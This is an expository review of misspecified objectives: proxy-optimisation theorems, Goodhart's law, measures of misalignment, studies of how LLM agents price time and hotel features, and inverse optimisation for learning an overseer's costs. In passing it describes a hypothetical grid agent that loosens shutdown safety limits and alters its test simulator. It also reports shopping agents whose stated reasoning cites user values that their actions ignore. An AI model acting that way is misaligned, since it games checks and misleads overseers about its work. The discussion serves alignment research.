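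The harm also depends on which routes the planner can find. Suppose a better planner finds one that takes 8 minutes and 59 seconds and crosses 40 rooms. If the planner gives no weight to the number of rooms crossed, it will choose this route because it is one second faster than E, and the regret will rise to about 190.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when leaving something out of an objective is bound to end badly. They treat attributes as goods, so that more is always better. In the office these would be minutes saved and rooms left in peace. Their model makes five assumptions:

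- The person's utility depends on $L$ attributes and rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. A function $C$ of the attributes also rises with each of them, and a state of the world is possible only if $C$ is at most zero.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The agent's objective covers only $J$ of the attributes, with $J<L$, and rises with each of those.
- The agent keeps changing the world until its objective gets as high as it can go.

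They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective does mention. That would raise the objective, so the process would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. For any level of utility $u$, consider the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least $u$, ignoring the floors. This set must be *compact*, which here means roughly that anyone who moves far enough in any direction either runs out of resources or falls below $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the set is compact for every $u$ if and only if every incomplete objective can push utility arbitrarily low, provided that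 the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

They also describe a kind of world that meets the condition. Define the *sensitivity* of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the amount of the attribute and $U$ is the person's utility. This is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. The condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, given two technical assumptions about the shape of $U$ and $C$. The delivery routes show a similar pattern, with each further minute saved costing more rooms. But a building has only so many rooms and routes, so the robot's regret does have a limit. The theorem supposes that the agent can always make one more trade.

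The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but include only two of these in its objective. In the simulation, total utility rose at first and later fell below its starting level, whichever two they chose.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, disputes how much the second theorem explains. One of his objections is that the theorem only shows what happens if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. In his example, utility is $x+y$, the limit on resources is $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and neither attribute can fall below zero. An agent that cares only about $x$ ends with $x\approx 4.25$ and $y=0$, so utility is about 4.25. That is a gain if the agent started with 2 of each attribute, for a utility of 4, but a loss if it started with 3 of each, for a utility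 of 6.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although an incomplete objective can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two conditions in its place. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best possible state keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor, so the agent never reaches a best state. Under *Actual Balance*, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and today's state is better than any possible state with that attribute at its floor, so the agent leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

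The overseer's loss from the agent's plan can be measured against the best plan, which gives the regret, or against having no agent. Suppose that without the robot the overseer would carry the parcel herself, at a cost of 30. Route A costs her 25, so the robot is still useful despite a regret of 6. Route E costs her 49, so she would be better off carrying the parcel herself.

### Living with an incomplete objective

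Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several changes to their model restore the benefit. The simplest is to forbid the agent from altering anything its objective leaves out, so that every gain in the stated objective is a real gain. A robot that replaces a courier on route B would have to keep to one room and could only look for faster ways to do so. The rule also blocks good trades. If the courier used C, the robot could never switch to B, even though B is slightly better for the overseer.

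Another change is to let the person revise the objective as the world changes. This fails if the agent may destroy a great deal of one thing for a tiny gain in another, because the only safe instruction is then to switch it off. It works if the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces unmentioned attributes only to improve the ones named in its objective. The person names the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, and utility is sure to rise as long as the world stays close to where it was. She has to update the list before the world changes too much, so the agent must act slowly relative to how quickly she reacts. If the agent also holds all unmentioned attributes fixed, and the person always names the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state.

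Neth points out that this last method requires her to measure every attribute and how much each one matters in every state, and someone who could do that would hardly need an incomplete objective. He suggests a weaker method, in which she lets the agent work until things seem to be getting worse, then stops it and writes a better objective. She needs only a rough sense of whether things are improving, but the method isn't guaranteed to lead to a good outcome, and it depends on her noticing the decline and the agent letting her stop it.

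### What more powerful optimisation changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent ignores some attributes completely, but an agent that values every attribute a person values can also do harm if it trades them off at different rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the possible states are bounded, for any Pareto-optimal state, including the one the person likes least, some objective of this kind drives the world to it. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but ends up sacrificing satisfaction entirely. In the office, the robot goes down E if the cost per room is anywhere between 0 and 0.2, as it does when that cost is left out.

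Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such objectives exist, not how likely training is to produce one. An agent that gives every attribute some value will at least end at a Pareto-optimal state. The available options determine how bad the worst such state can be. With only A, B and C available, the overseer's regret is at most 6 at any positive price.

Other researchers have asked how the harm changes as the agent searches through more plans. Their question is related to *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose the agent scores each plan by its true worth plus an error, and picks the highest score from a larger and larger pool. An extremely high score may reflect great worth or a large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends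 on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. As the tail gets heavier, extra optimisation goes from useless, which they call the weak form of the law, to harmful, the strong form. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which very large true values are more common than very large errors and optimisation keeps helping.

Earlier analyses assumed that the error is independent of the goal. That is unrealistic for the robot, whose fastest routes are fast because they cut through rooms. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They find that if extreme values of both the goal and the error are rare, the link between them doesn't change the kind of effect optimisation has. They also construct a case with frequent large errors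 in which too much optimisation does harm.

A small error can also build up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward $M$ at its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn that reward again. If the stated reward also gives $M/20$ at a stepping stone, the agent maximizes the stated reward by staying there forever. The bound on regret has the same structure. The error in the weight is small, but the agent's plan and the best plan differ enormously in how much time they spend at the stepping stone.

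In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how many bits of information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain to make a very capable agent safe. Their lower bound is roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to cover. The designer has to cover many because any particular one will probably turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. They imagine such an agent running an energy grid, with instructions to reduce outages and pass its tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns and alters the simulator that tests it.

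Much of the main theorem's result depends on its assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. When the cost is set per room, by contrast, a single number determines the ranking of every route in the building. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that a designer would still have to cover a huge number of groups. Whether that is true of a particular job depends on whether a short list of attributes captures what people care about. Such a list might be enough for handling parcels, but that is much less plausible for managing a power grid.

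The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a harmless default and is penalized for straying from it. Under a mild condition, no matter how little information the objective contains, some combination of objective and penalty strength does better than the default. In the office, a robot that considers only the three usual routes never finds E. But limiting the search can also hide a good route, and the theorem doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be.

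*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes replacing the single objective with several partial ones, each with its own threshold for an acceptable loss. An office might ask for delivery within 20 minutes and through at most one room, which B and C satisfy and A and E do not. The agent then has no reason to go through 32 more rooms to save one second. This works only if somebody has thought to set a limit on rooms, and Neth makes the same point about sets of objectives in general.

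### Measures of the disagreement

The simplest measure is the distance between the stated weights and the overseer's. It requires no planning, but it ignores which routes are available. With route E available and a true price of 5, stated prices of 0.1 and 0.3 are almost equally far from the true price, but they lead to regrets of 30 and 6. The distance also depends on units, so measuring privacy in square metres instead of rooms would change it without changing any route.

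Another approach is to compare the plans, for instance by counting the steps they don't share. This at least shows whether the error affected the choice. But using an identical lift next to the original one could change many of the robot's steps without harming anybody, while a single extra step could take it into an isolation room.

Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026), in *ARCANE*, compare the values assigned to outcomes. In their system, a managing agent questions a person and turns the answers into weighted criteria for other agents to follow. The *utility gap* is the average squared difference between the person's true utility $U^*$ and the stand-in $\hat u$ that the agents use:

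$$\mathcal{L}_U=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(U^*-\hat u)^2\bigr]$$

Forgetting 4 minutes' worth of wear on the lift, an error that is the same for every route, gives an average gap of 16 across routes A, B and C but no regret. Valuing a room at 1 when it is worth 2.1 gives an average gap of only 4, but it changes which route the agent chooses. Masters and colleagues also use the condition that $\hat u$ must rank outcomes in the same order as $U^*$, which constant errors don't affect. This guarantees zero regret if the agent finds the top-ranked outcome, but it is stricter than necessary. For example, valuing a room at 3 or at 5 changes whether A ranks above C, but B ranks first either way.

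One can also count how often a wrong weight changes the choice, but this count doesn't measure the harm. Changing 50 deliveries in 100 might add a loss of only 0.2 each, or 10 in total, while changing 2 could do more harm if one of them is the route through 40 rooms. Cross and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a closely related measure, the rate at which two valuations disagree about states of the world. If the person considers no state perfect, disagreement about a single state is enough for catastrophe. They describe a railway agent that agrees with its operators about three of the four settings of two switches but gives its highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. They also show that in a continuous world such cases exist however small the rate of disagreement. A wrong weight per room can't produce such an isolated error, because it affects every route in proportion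 to its number of rooms, but an objective learned from examples might.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment in a group as the probability that two randomly chosen members, human or artificial, have incompatible goals on some matter. If six people in an office insist on route B and four on C, the formula gives 48%. Because it counts conflicts without weighing their harm, it would give the same figure whether the losing side lost one minute or thirty. The measure is useful for finding how divided a group is, which cannot be measured by regret for a single overseer.

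Regret comes closest to what the overseer cares about, since it is zero when the error is harmless and grows with what she loses. But computing it requires her true weights and her best plan. Before a plan is chosen, an agent can only use the average or the worst regret over the weights she might have. Regret also depends on which alternatives people have found. If nobody had found B, the regret of A would appear to be 5, measured against C.

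### Waste is a different fault

Some plans are bad no matter how you weigh their costs. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, propose a framework for finding these in the work of language-model agents. It tracks the computing resources and money each step uses and the risk it adds, and separately tracks what the step contributes to the result. A run counts as misaligned if the agent could have achieved at least as good a result at a lower cost, or a better result at no extra cost. One example is an agent that keeps rereading old tool outputs it no longer needs. Another is an agent that picks a cheap, unreliable tool and spends more on retries than a reliable one would have cost.

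For routes that all deliver the parcel, comparing the separate costs one by one tests whether a route is Pareto-optimal. This has the advantage of needing no weights, but it detects only waste. Route A passes, and so does route E, despite its regret of 30, because no other route is as fast. An overseer in a great hurry might choose E herself.

A plan can have both faults. For example, a route of 11 minutes through 4 rooms costs the overseer 31, for a regret of 12. Route A is faster and passes through fewer rooms, so a better planner would choose it and save her 6. The other 6 is the difference between A and B, and only a better price for rooms would recover it.

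Whether an expense looks wasteful also depends on which costs someone recorded. Suppose one software-writing agent checks its work, and another skips the checks but happens to produce the same result. If the accounts list only computing costs, the checks were waste. But a person may have spent twenty minutes reviewing the unchecked version, and Liu and Li note that existing evaluations don't track whether an agent's savings shift expense to its reviewers. Once the accounts include the reviewer's time, neither run is better on every cost, and the choice depends on how much that time is worth.

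## Do current AI agents put the same price on costs as people do?

The delivery robot works from numbers that a person gave it. An assistant built on a large language model, a program that learns to write replies from huge amounts of text, often gets only a sentence such as "book me a room near the station". It has to choose between a cheap room and a quiet one without knowing how much quiet is worth to the person who asked. If it takes the quiet room at €20 extra but not at €40, it acts as though quiet is worth between €20 and €40 to that person. The weight that would reproduce its choices is its *implied price* for quiet.

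Usually nobody chose how much weight an AI agent gives to a plan's costs. That weight results from the model's training and the wording of the request, and the company that sells the agent may not know what it is. Anyone who wants to compare it with the weight people would give has to measure it first.

### Reading a price off an agent's choices

We can find the price an agent puts on a single inconvenience by varying the sum offered for accepting it. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six language models to act as an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions. The user has just arrived at an appointment she has already paid for, and she can get part of her money back if she agrees to a delay. She would wait in a room with snacks and a toilet, and she has no other commitments that day. The model has to answer yes or no. For a 60-minute delay, they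 tried 100 sums between €0.10 and €1,000 and repeated the experiment five times.

A model mostly refuses low offers and accepts high ones, with a mixture of answers in between. A *logistic curve* describes this kind of change. If $m$ is the sum offered (or its logarithm), the probability of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bm)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers that best fit the model's answers. The probability is one half when $m=-a/b$, and Cedro and colleagues take that sum as the model's price for the delay. The larger $b$ is, the more abruptly the answers switch from no to yes.

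Hotel rooms differ in several ways at once, so a single curve isn't enough. Economists use a *discrete choice model*, which gives each option a score:

$$U = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n - \beta_p \times \text{price}$$

The probability of choosing room A over room B follows a logistic curve in the difference between their scores. We fit the coefficients to a few hundred choices, then divide an attribute's coefficient by the coefficient of price. This gives the agent's *willingness to pay*, the extra money it would spend for one more unit of that attribute. The ratio doesn't depend on how consistently the agent chooses. If every coefficient doubled, the agent would pick the higher-scoring room more reliably, but its willingness to pay would stay the same.

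Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, fitted such a model to Gemini-3.1-Pro's choices. They measured every attribute in standard deviations and found a coefficient of 5.14 for free cancellation and 13.25 for price.

1. Half the rooms were refundable, which makes the standard deviation of that attribute 0.5. Going from a non-refundable room to a refundable one is a change of two standard deviations, so it adds 2 × 5.14 = 10.28 to the score.
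2. The nightly prices were 1,600, 2,000, 2,400, 2,800 and 3,200 Hong Kong dollars, with a standard deviation of about 566. Each extra dollar takes 13.25 / 566 = 0.0234 off the score.
3. Free cancellation is therefore worth 10.28 / 0.0234, or about 439 Hong Kong dollars a night.

### Models disagree with one another

The six models in Cedro and colleagues' study priced the hour in the waiting room at anywhere from €0.20 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to €11.09 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). If the user were offered €3 to wait, Gemini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 would usually accept for her, while GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude would usually decline. At €20 all six would accept, so the differences between them would do no harm.

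Some of the other answers are hard to reconcile with any sensible price. Llama and Gemini accepted about €1 for delays of up to five hours, while Mixtral turned down €1,000 to walk 10 kilometres. Each model had at least one kind of scenario in which it rejected or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. People also turn down free money for this reason, but the refusals still mean that a smooth curve describes the models only approximately.

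Nobody asked people these questions, so we cannot tell from the study which model is closest to a typical user. But the models cannot all be close, because the highest price is 55 times the lowest. Whatever an overseer thinks an hour of her time is worth, at least one of the six models is off by a factor of seven or more.

Newer models have since replaced all six. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on five of the newer models, and also told each model the user's country. For users in Europe, the average price of the hour ran from 6.30 US dollars for GLM-5.2 to 20.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For users in Africa, it ran from 1.10 for GLM-5.2 to 16.50 for Mistral Large 3. The gap between models for users in Europe is much narrower than 55 to 1, but the models may not be converging. The offers ran only from 1 to 25 dollars, and He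 and colleagues recorded any price outside that range as the nearest end of it, which hides part of the spread. They also tested the small Haiku and Mini versions of Claude and GPT, which are not their makers' strongest models.

A country's mean income accounted for more than 80% of the variation in price between countries for two of the five models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and less than 40% for the other three. Economists often value time by what a person could have earned in it, so a link with income is defensible. But if the model is given only the user's country, it assigns a well-paid user in a poor country the same price as an average person there.

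Hotel bookings show the same disagreement. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and estimated how much each would pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale, at a nightly rate of 250 dollars. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the amount ranged from 68 dollars for Gemma2 9B to 1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of 247 dollars a night and Phi-4 Mini at 393.

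Kireyev found that more capable models chose more consistently, but that capability did little to predict their preferences. Within one family, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for the review point, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini $222, and the smallest, Nano, $500. An overseer who switched to Nano to save on computing could end up with more expensive hotels. Kireyev could not estimate a price for five of the 28 models because they picked the first hotel listed in 88% to 100% of cases.

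### Models compared with people

Reusens and colleagues could compare the models' willingness to pay for hotel rooms with people's, because they took their room attributes from a 2015 choice study that Masiero, Heo and Pan ran for a medium-sized hotel in Hong Kong. They gave three models 240 pairs of rooms built from these attributes. The table shows willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars a night.

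| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro | People (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Free smartphone with data | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

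All three models would pay more than people for the club and for free cancellation but less for the view, so they are neither consistently stingy nor consistently extravagant. Gemini-3.1-Pro would add free cancellation for 300 dollars, which is 178 dollars more than it was worth to the average participant. It would also turn down a harbour view for 400 dollars, although the average participant would have gained 371 dollars by taking it.

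A model isn't necessarily wrong where it differs from the human figures in the last column, which Reusens and colleagues use only to give a sense of scale. Those figures come from one hotel more than a decade ago, and tastes may have changed. Travellers may well value free cancellation more since the pandemic, and a free smartphone is less useful to a visitor whose own phone works abroad. Adjusting for inflation raises all the human figures by about 18%, which doesn't change the overall pattern.

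Kireyev also compared models with published research on human bookers and concluded that, among models that responded to the options at all, the value placed on quality was above the range found for people. He cautions that the dollar amounts depend on how the choice is presented, though the models' ranking stays much the same. He and colleagues, however, cite work by Yan and others (2026) that found strong agreement between language models and people on the value of travel time.

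A fairer test gives people and models the same tasks at about the same time. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) did this with 30 tasks, 100 paid participants in the United States and six models. Each model did every task 100 times. On 21 of the tasks, all six models differed from the people by more than chance would explain.

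A few of the tasks involved paying extra for something. Participants could buy a fruit basket at a farmers' market for 50 dollars or at a chain store for 45, and 76% of them chose the market. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose the market, while the other five models chose it at most 5% of the time. In another task, participants could buy batteries from a shop that sells its customers' data or from one that doesn't but charges 2.50 dollars more. Every model paid the extra every time, compared with 70% of the people. When asked to add a tip to a restaurant bill, people gave 19.1% on average, Gemini 1.5 Pro 18.9% and GPT-3.5 9.0%.

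Each task offered only one price difference, so these choices give only limits on what participants would pay. About three quarters of them valued buying from the market at 5 dollars or more, but we can't tell whether they would have paid 10. Participants also spent no real money, and Arunasalam and colleagues point out that they may have picked whatever looked most ethical, which would inflate the share who chose the market. The researchers collected the models' answers in August and September 2024, so the comparison includes no model released since then.

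### The price changes with the wording

Some models' implied prices changed a great deal when Cedro and colleagues varied their waiting-room question in ten ways, which makes those prices less useful. The table gives the price of the 60-minute delay in euros.

| Model | Original question | Asked in the first person | Reasoning before the answer | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | under 0.10 | 0.70 |
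| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 1.51 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 3.23 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 0.55 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 10.50 | 5.94 |

In the first-person version, where the user herself asks for help with the decision, GPT-4o's price falls by more than half. Llama's price barely changes, but it refuses every offer up to €1,000 when the question is in Chinese. Letting the models reason before they answer eliminates most of the refusals of free money, but it also lowers all six prices.

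The newer models that He and colleagues tested differ in how much their prices change with wording. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 gave fairly stable prices across three wordings. Mistral Large 3's prices averaged between 9 and 18 dollars by continent under two of the wordings, but under the third it gave the maximum of 25 dollars for all 193 countries.

When an agent reads a seller's descriptions, the seller can partly determine how much weight the agent gives each feature. The prompt in Reusens and colleagues' study described the hotel club at some length, including its breakfast and its evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When they cut the description to a bare mention, all three models' willingness to pay for the club fell by about half. When they added a passage about sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view, willingness to pay for the view nearly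 doubled for Gemini-3.1-Pro and more than quadrupled for the other two models.

People's weights also vary with the question, as von Nitzsch and Weber found when they changed the range of an attribute. We can't say whether the models are less consistent than people without a human group that answered the same reworded questions. Arunasalam and colleagues rephrased two of their tasks in three ways and saw only occasional differences. Changing the order of the options had a large effect on all six models, but no order brought their answers close to the participants' answers.

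### What agents do on a shopping site

Questions with two options don't test most of what an agent does when it shops, such as searching, filtering and deciding when to stop. For *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built copies of six popular websites, including a shop, a flight finder and a restaurant guide, and gave four agents 14 tasks on them. The agents were OpenAI's Operator and three others that ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. In some runs the instructions gave only the task, while in others they also named something the user valued, such as frugality, tradition or luxury.

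When the agents were given no values to follow, they bought cheap products. With the available products ranked by price from 0 (cheapest) to 100 (most expensive), the headphones they chose ranked 9 on average, the milk 28 and the shoes 42. They often justified a purchase by saying it was affordable or discounted, and used customer ratings when they couldn't clearly choose by price.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 55 runs without stated values covered 14 tasks, so the figure for each product is based on about four purchases. A recommender system also ranked the search results, and agents tended to take an early one, so part of the pattern may be due to the ranking. No people did the tasks, and many people buy cheap milk, so we don't know that they would have spent more than the agents.

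Naming a value usually changed what an agent did, but sometimes it changed only what the agent wrote. For example, an agent working for a user who valued tradition wrote that it would look for a family-owned or long-established café, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call this a *reasoning–action gap*. It was most common when something on the page, such as a discount badge, caught the agent's attention. Agents told to be frugal picked the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less, and described this as the frugal choice.

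The badges also shortened the agents' searches. When the instructions named a value, agents running on GPT-4o took an average of 5.9 steps without promotional badges and 2.6 with them. The effect held when the researchers controlled for the type of task, which they did because only six of the 14 tasks had badges. For the overseer, an explanation that mentions her values is poor evidence that the agent gave them any weight. She would learn more from seeing the price of the headphones next to that of the cheapest comparable pair.

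### Requirements that get no weight

An agent can also give a cost no weight at all, as the delivery robot did when nobody had told it about private rooms. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested how often agents meet requirements that a user would take for granted. In one scenario, the user asks a phone assistant to connect a colleague's earphones so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The phone is set to play stereo sound, mostly on the right, so an agent that only makes the connection does what the user said but leaves one listener hearing very little. Other scenarios involve deleting files that have no backup or forwarding emails that contain confidential remarks.

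GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models tested on 205 scenarios. It met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios and, on average, 72.7% of the requirements in a scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 met every requirement in 39.5% of scenarios, and the weakest model did so in 4.9%.

These figures don't measure how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, which removed the requests that every model handles well. Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phones from written rules, and GPT-5.2 graded the results. The simulation gave the same outcome for the same actions 98.6% of the time, but that doesn't show it was realistic. The researchers and their expert reviewers decided what a user would expect, without surveying users. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, though real assistants often can.

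The agents often failed because they didn't check what their actions would affect, rather than because they weighed the costs wrongly. When Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs, they found many agents that had never looked at the calendar or the existing settings before acting. Such an agent may give the right things enough weight but not know that they are at stake, so giving the sound balance a higher weight, for example, would not help if the agent never checks it.

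### From people in general to one overseer

Suppose an agent chose the farmers' market at random 76% of the time, matching the overall rate among Arunasalam and colleagues' participants. It would make the choice an individual user would have made only about 64% of the time, because it would sometimes buy from the chain store for people who prefer the market, and from the market for people who prefer the chain store. An agent that always chose the market would be right 76% of the time, but wrong for every user who prefers the chain store. Arunasalam and colleagues make the same point about environmentally friendly products, arguing that an assistant should follow the habits of the person it works for, even if it could reproduce the average exactly.

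Averages also hide how much people differ in what they would pay. Kireyev notes that sensitivity to price varies severalfold between households and between types of tourist. The figure of 771 Hong Kong dollars for a harbour view could therefore be far too high for one guest and far too low for another, and an agent that used that figure for everyone would often be wrong.

Telling an agent about its overseer changes the prices it puts on things, but doesn't reliably make them match the overseer's. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini-3.1-Pro picked the cheaper room every time, whatever else the more expensive one offered. When they described a business traveller whose company was paying, the price the model's choices implied for club access rose from 849 to more than 92,000 Hong Kong dollars a night, because the price of the room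 had almost stopped affecting its choice. Business travellers in the 2015 study would have paid 513 Hong Kong dollars. Examples of past choices can have a similar effect. After seeing three choices in which the user took the more expensive room, the models put a price on club access that was between 6 and 10 times as high as before.

Measuring an agent's implied price is still useful to an overseer who knows her own. If she would want €8 for an hour's wait and her agent would accept €5.32, they disagree only about offers between those two sums, and she can tell it to refuse anything under €8. The measurement has to use the instructions and language the agent will work with, since either can change the result. Her own price has to come from what she says or the plans she chooses.

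## Can the overseer's costs be worked out from the plans they prefer?

Suppose the overseer picks B from the three routes but never says how many extra minutes she would accept to avoid a private room. Her choice still limits that number. If it is $w$, preferring B to A means that $14+w<10+3w$, so $w$ is above the switching point of 2. Preferring B to C means that $w$ is below the other switching point, 6.

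The same reasoning works with any number of attributes. If she prefers plan $\pi$ to plan $\pi'$, her weights must satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i\bigl(x_i(\pi')-x_i(\pi)\bigr)>0$$

This is a linear inequality, so it rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is a line with two unknown weights and a plane with three. Several comparisons together leave a flat-sided region of possible weights. An attribute that the two plans use equally drops out of the sum. All three routes use the lift once, so we can't learn from her choice among them how much she minds wear on the lift.

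In this building, the robot only needs to know that she counts going through a room as equal to between 2 and 6 extra minutes, because B is the best route throughout that range. Another building may require a narrower range. Suppose the robot can reach an office there in 12 minutes by going through 2 rooms, or in 21 minutes by going through none. The routes are equally good if she counts each room as 4.5 minutes, so the robot doesn't yet know which one she would want. If she picks the longer route, she must count each room as between 4.5 and 6 minutes.

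### The smallest change that explains a choice

Ordinary optimisation starts from costs and finds the best plan. *Inverse optimisation* starts from a plan and finds costs that would make it the best. Many different costs usually would, so Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, look for the ones closest to the costs already stated. For stated weights $w$ and a preferred plan $\pi_0$, the problem is

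$$\min_{w'}\ \sum_i |w'_i-w_i| \quad\text{such that}\quad C_{w'}(\pi_0)\le C_{w'}(\pi)\ \text{ for every plan } \pi$$

They also study a version that minimises the largest single change instead of the total.

Geophysicists were the first to work on such problems. They divide the ground into cells and want to know how long a seismic wave takes to pass from one cell to the next. They cannot measure this directly, but they can record when waves from an earthquake reach various stations. If each wave takes the fastest path, the arrival times give information about the rock in between. Ahuja and Orlin also describe a use in traffic planning, where an authority looks for the lowest tolls that would make drivers choose the routes it wants.

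The reason for making the smallest change differs between the two cases. A traffic authority has good reason to keep a toll low because tolls are a burden. The rock already has some true transmission time, so staying close to the starting figures makes sense only if those figures were nearly right. The same applies to an overseer, who already has some true valuation of the costs.

When every segment of a path has its own cost, Ahuja and Orlin's method needs only one ordinary shortest-path calculation:

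1. Find the cheapest path under the stated costs.
2. Take each segment that is on the preferred path but not on the cheapest one. Work out how much more it costs to reach the segment's far end through that segment than by the cheapest way.
3. Subtract that amount from the segment's cost, and leave all other costs alone.

In the office, this would lower the total cost of the corridors on route B by 2, so B would tie with A at 13. That fits the overseer's choice, but the weight on private rooms stays at 1, so the robot would make the same mistake in the next building. To learn anything about rooms in general, it has to leave the corridor costs as they are and change only the weight on private rooms. The smallest change that makes B optimal raises that weight from 1 to 2.

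Her own price is 5. The calculation shows correctly that the stated price is too low, but it puts the error at 1 when it is 4. With a single unknown weight, this method never overstates the error, because it stops at the nearest edge of the range that her choices allow. Its answer is therefore a useful lower limit but a poor estimate. At the calculated price of 2, routes A and B both cost 16, so the robot could propose either. The price must be somewhat above 2 before the robot will reliably propose B.

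When several weights are unknown, the smallest change can be to the wrong one. Suppose route A also crosses five stretches of carpet, B and C cross none, and carpet has a stated weight of zero. Under the stated weights, B costs 2 more than A. Raising the room weight by 1 closes this gap, but so does raising the carpet weight by only 0.4, because the routes differ by five stretches of carpet and only two rooms. The method would therefore raise the carpet weight, whether or not the overseer cares about carpet. Ahuja and Orlin allow each change to have its own multiplier, so an engineer who is confident about the carpet weight can give changes to it a large multiplier. But the result then depends on knowing in advance which weight is likely to be wrong.

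An overseer may also describe only part of the plan she wants. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025) describes *partial* inverse problems, in which someone fixes a few decisions and the costs must change until at least one optimal plan includes them. If the overseer says only "no more than one room", B and C both qualify, and the smallest change in costs that makes either of them optimal again raises the price to 2.

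### Learning costs from several plans

One choice of plan gives little information about the costs of hundreds of possible actions. In *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024) try to learn the cost of every action from a collection of plans. Each plan may have a different starting point and goal, as when a navigation tool records the trips of many drivers. Earlier methods needed the total cost of every plan, but this one needs only the plans themselves. It assumes that whoever made them regarded each as the best available.

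Their algorithm, LACFIP<sup>k</sup>, has five steps:

1. For each observed plan, a planner generates up to $k$ other plans that reach the same goal.
2. The algorithm gives each action an unknown whole-number cost of at least 1. An observed plan counts as optimal if it costs no more than any of its alternatives.
3. It searches for costs that make as many observed plans optimal as possible.
4. Holding that number fixed, it searches again for the lowest total of all the action costs.
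5. Actions that have no bearing on whether the observed plans are optimal get a cost of 1.

If stated costs already exist, the fourth step can instead minimise the total change to them, a form of inverse optimisation for several plans at once. A stricter version requires the observed plans to cost less than every alternative, with no ties allowed.

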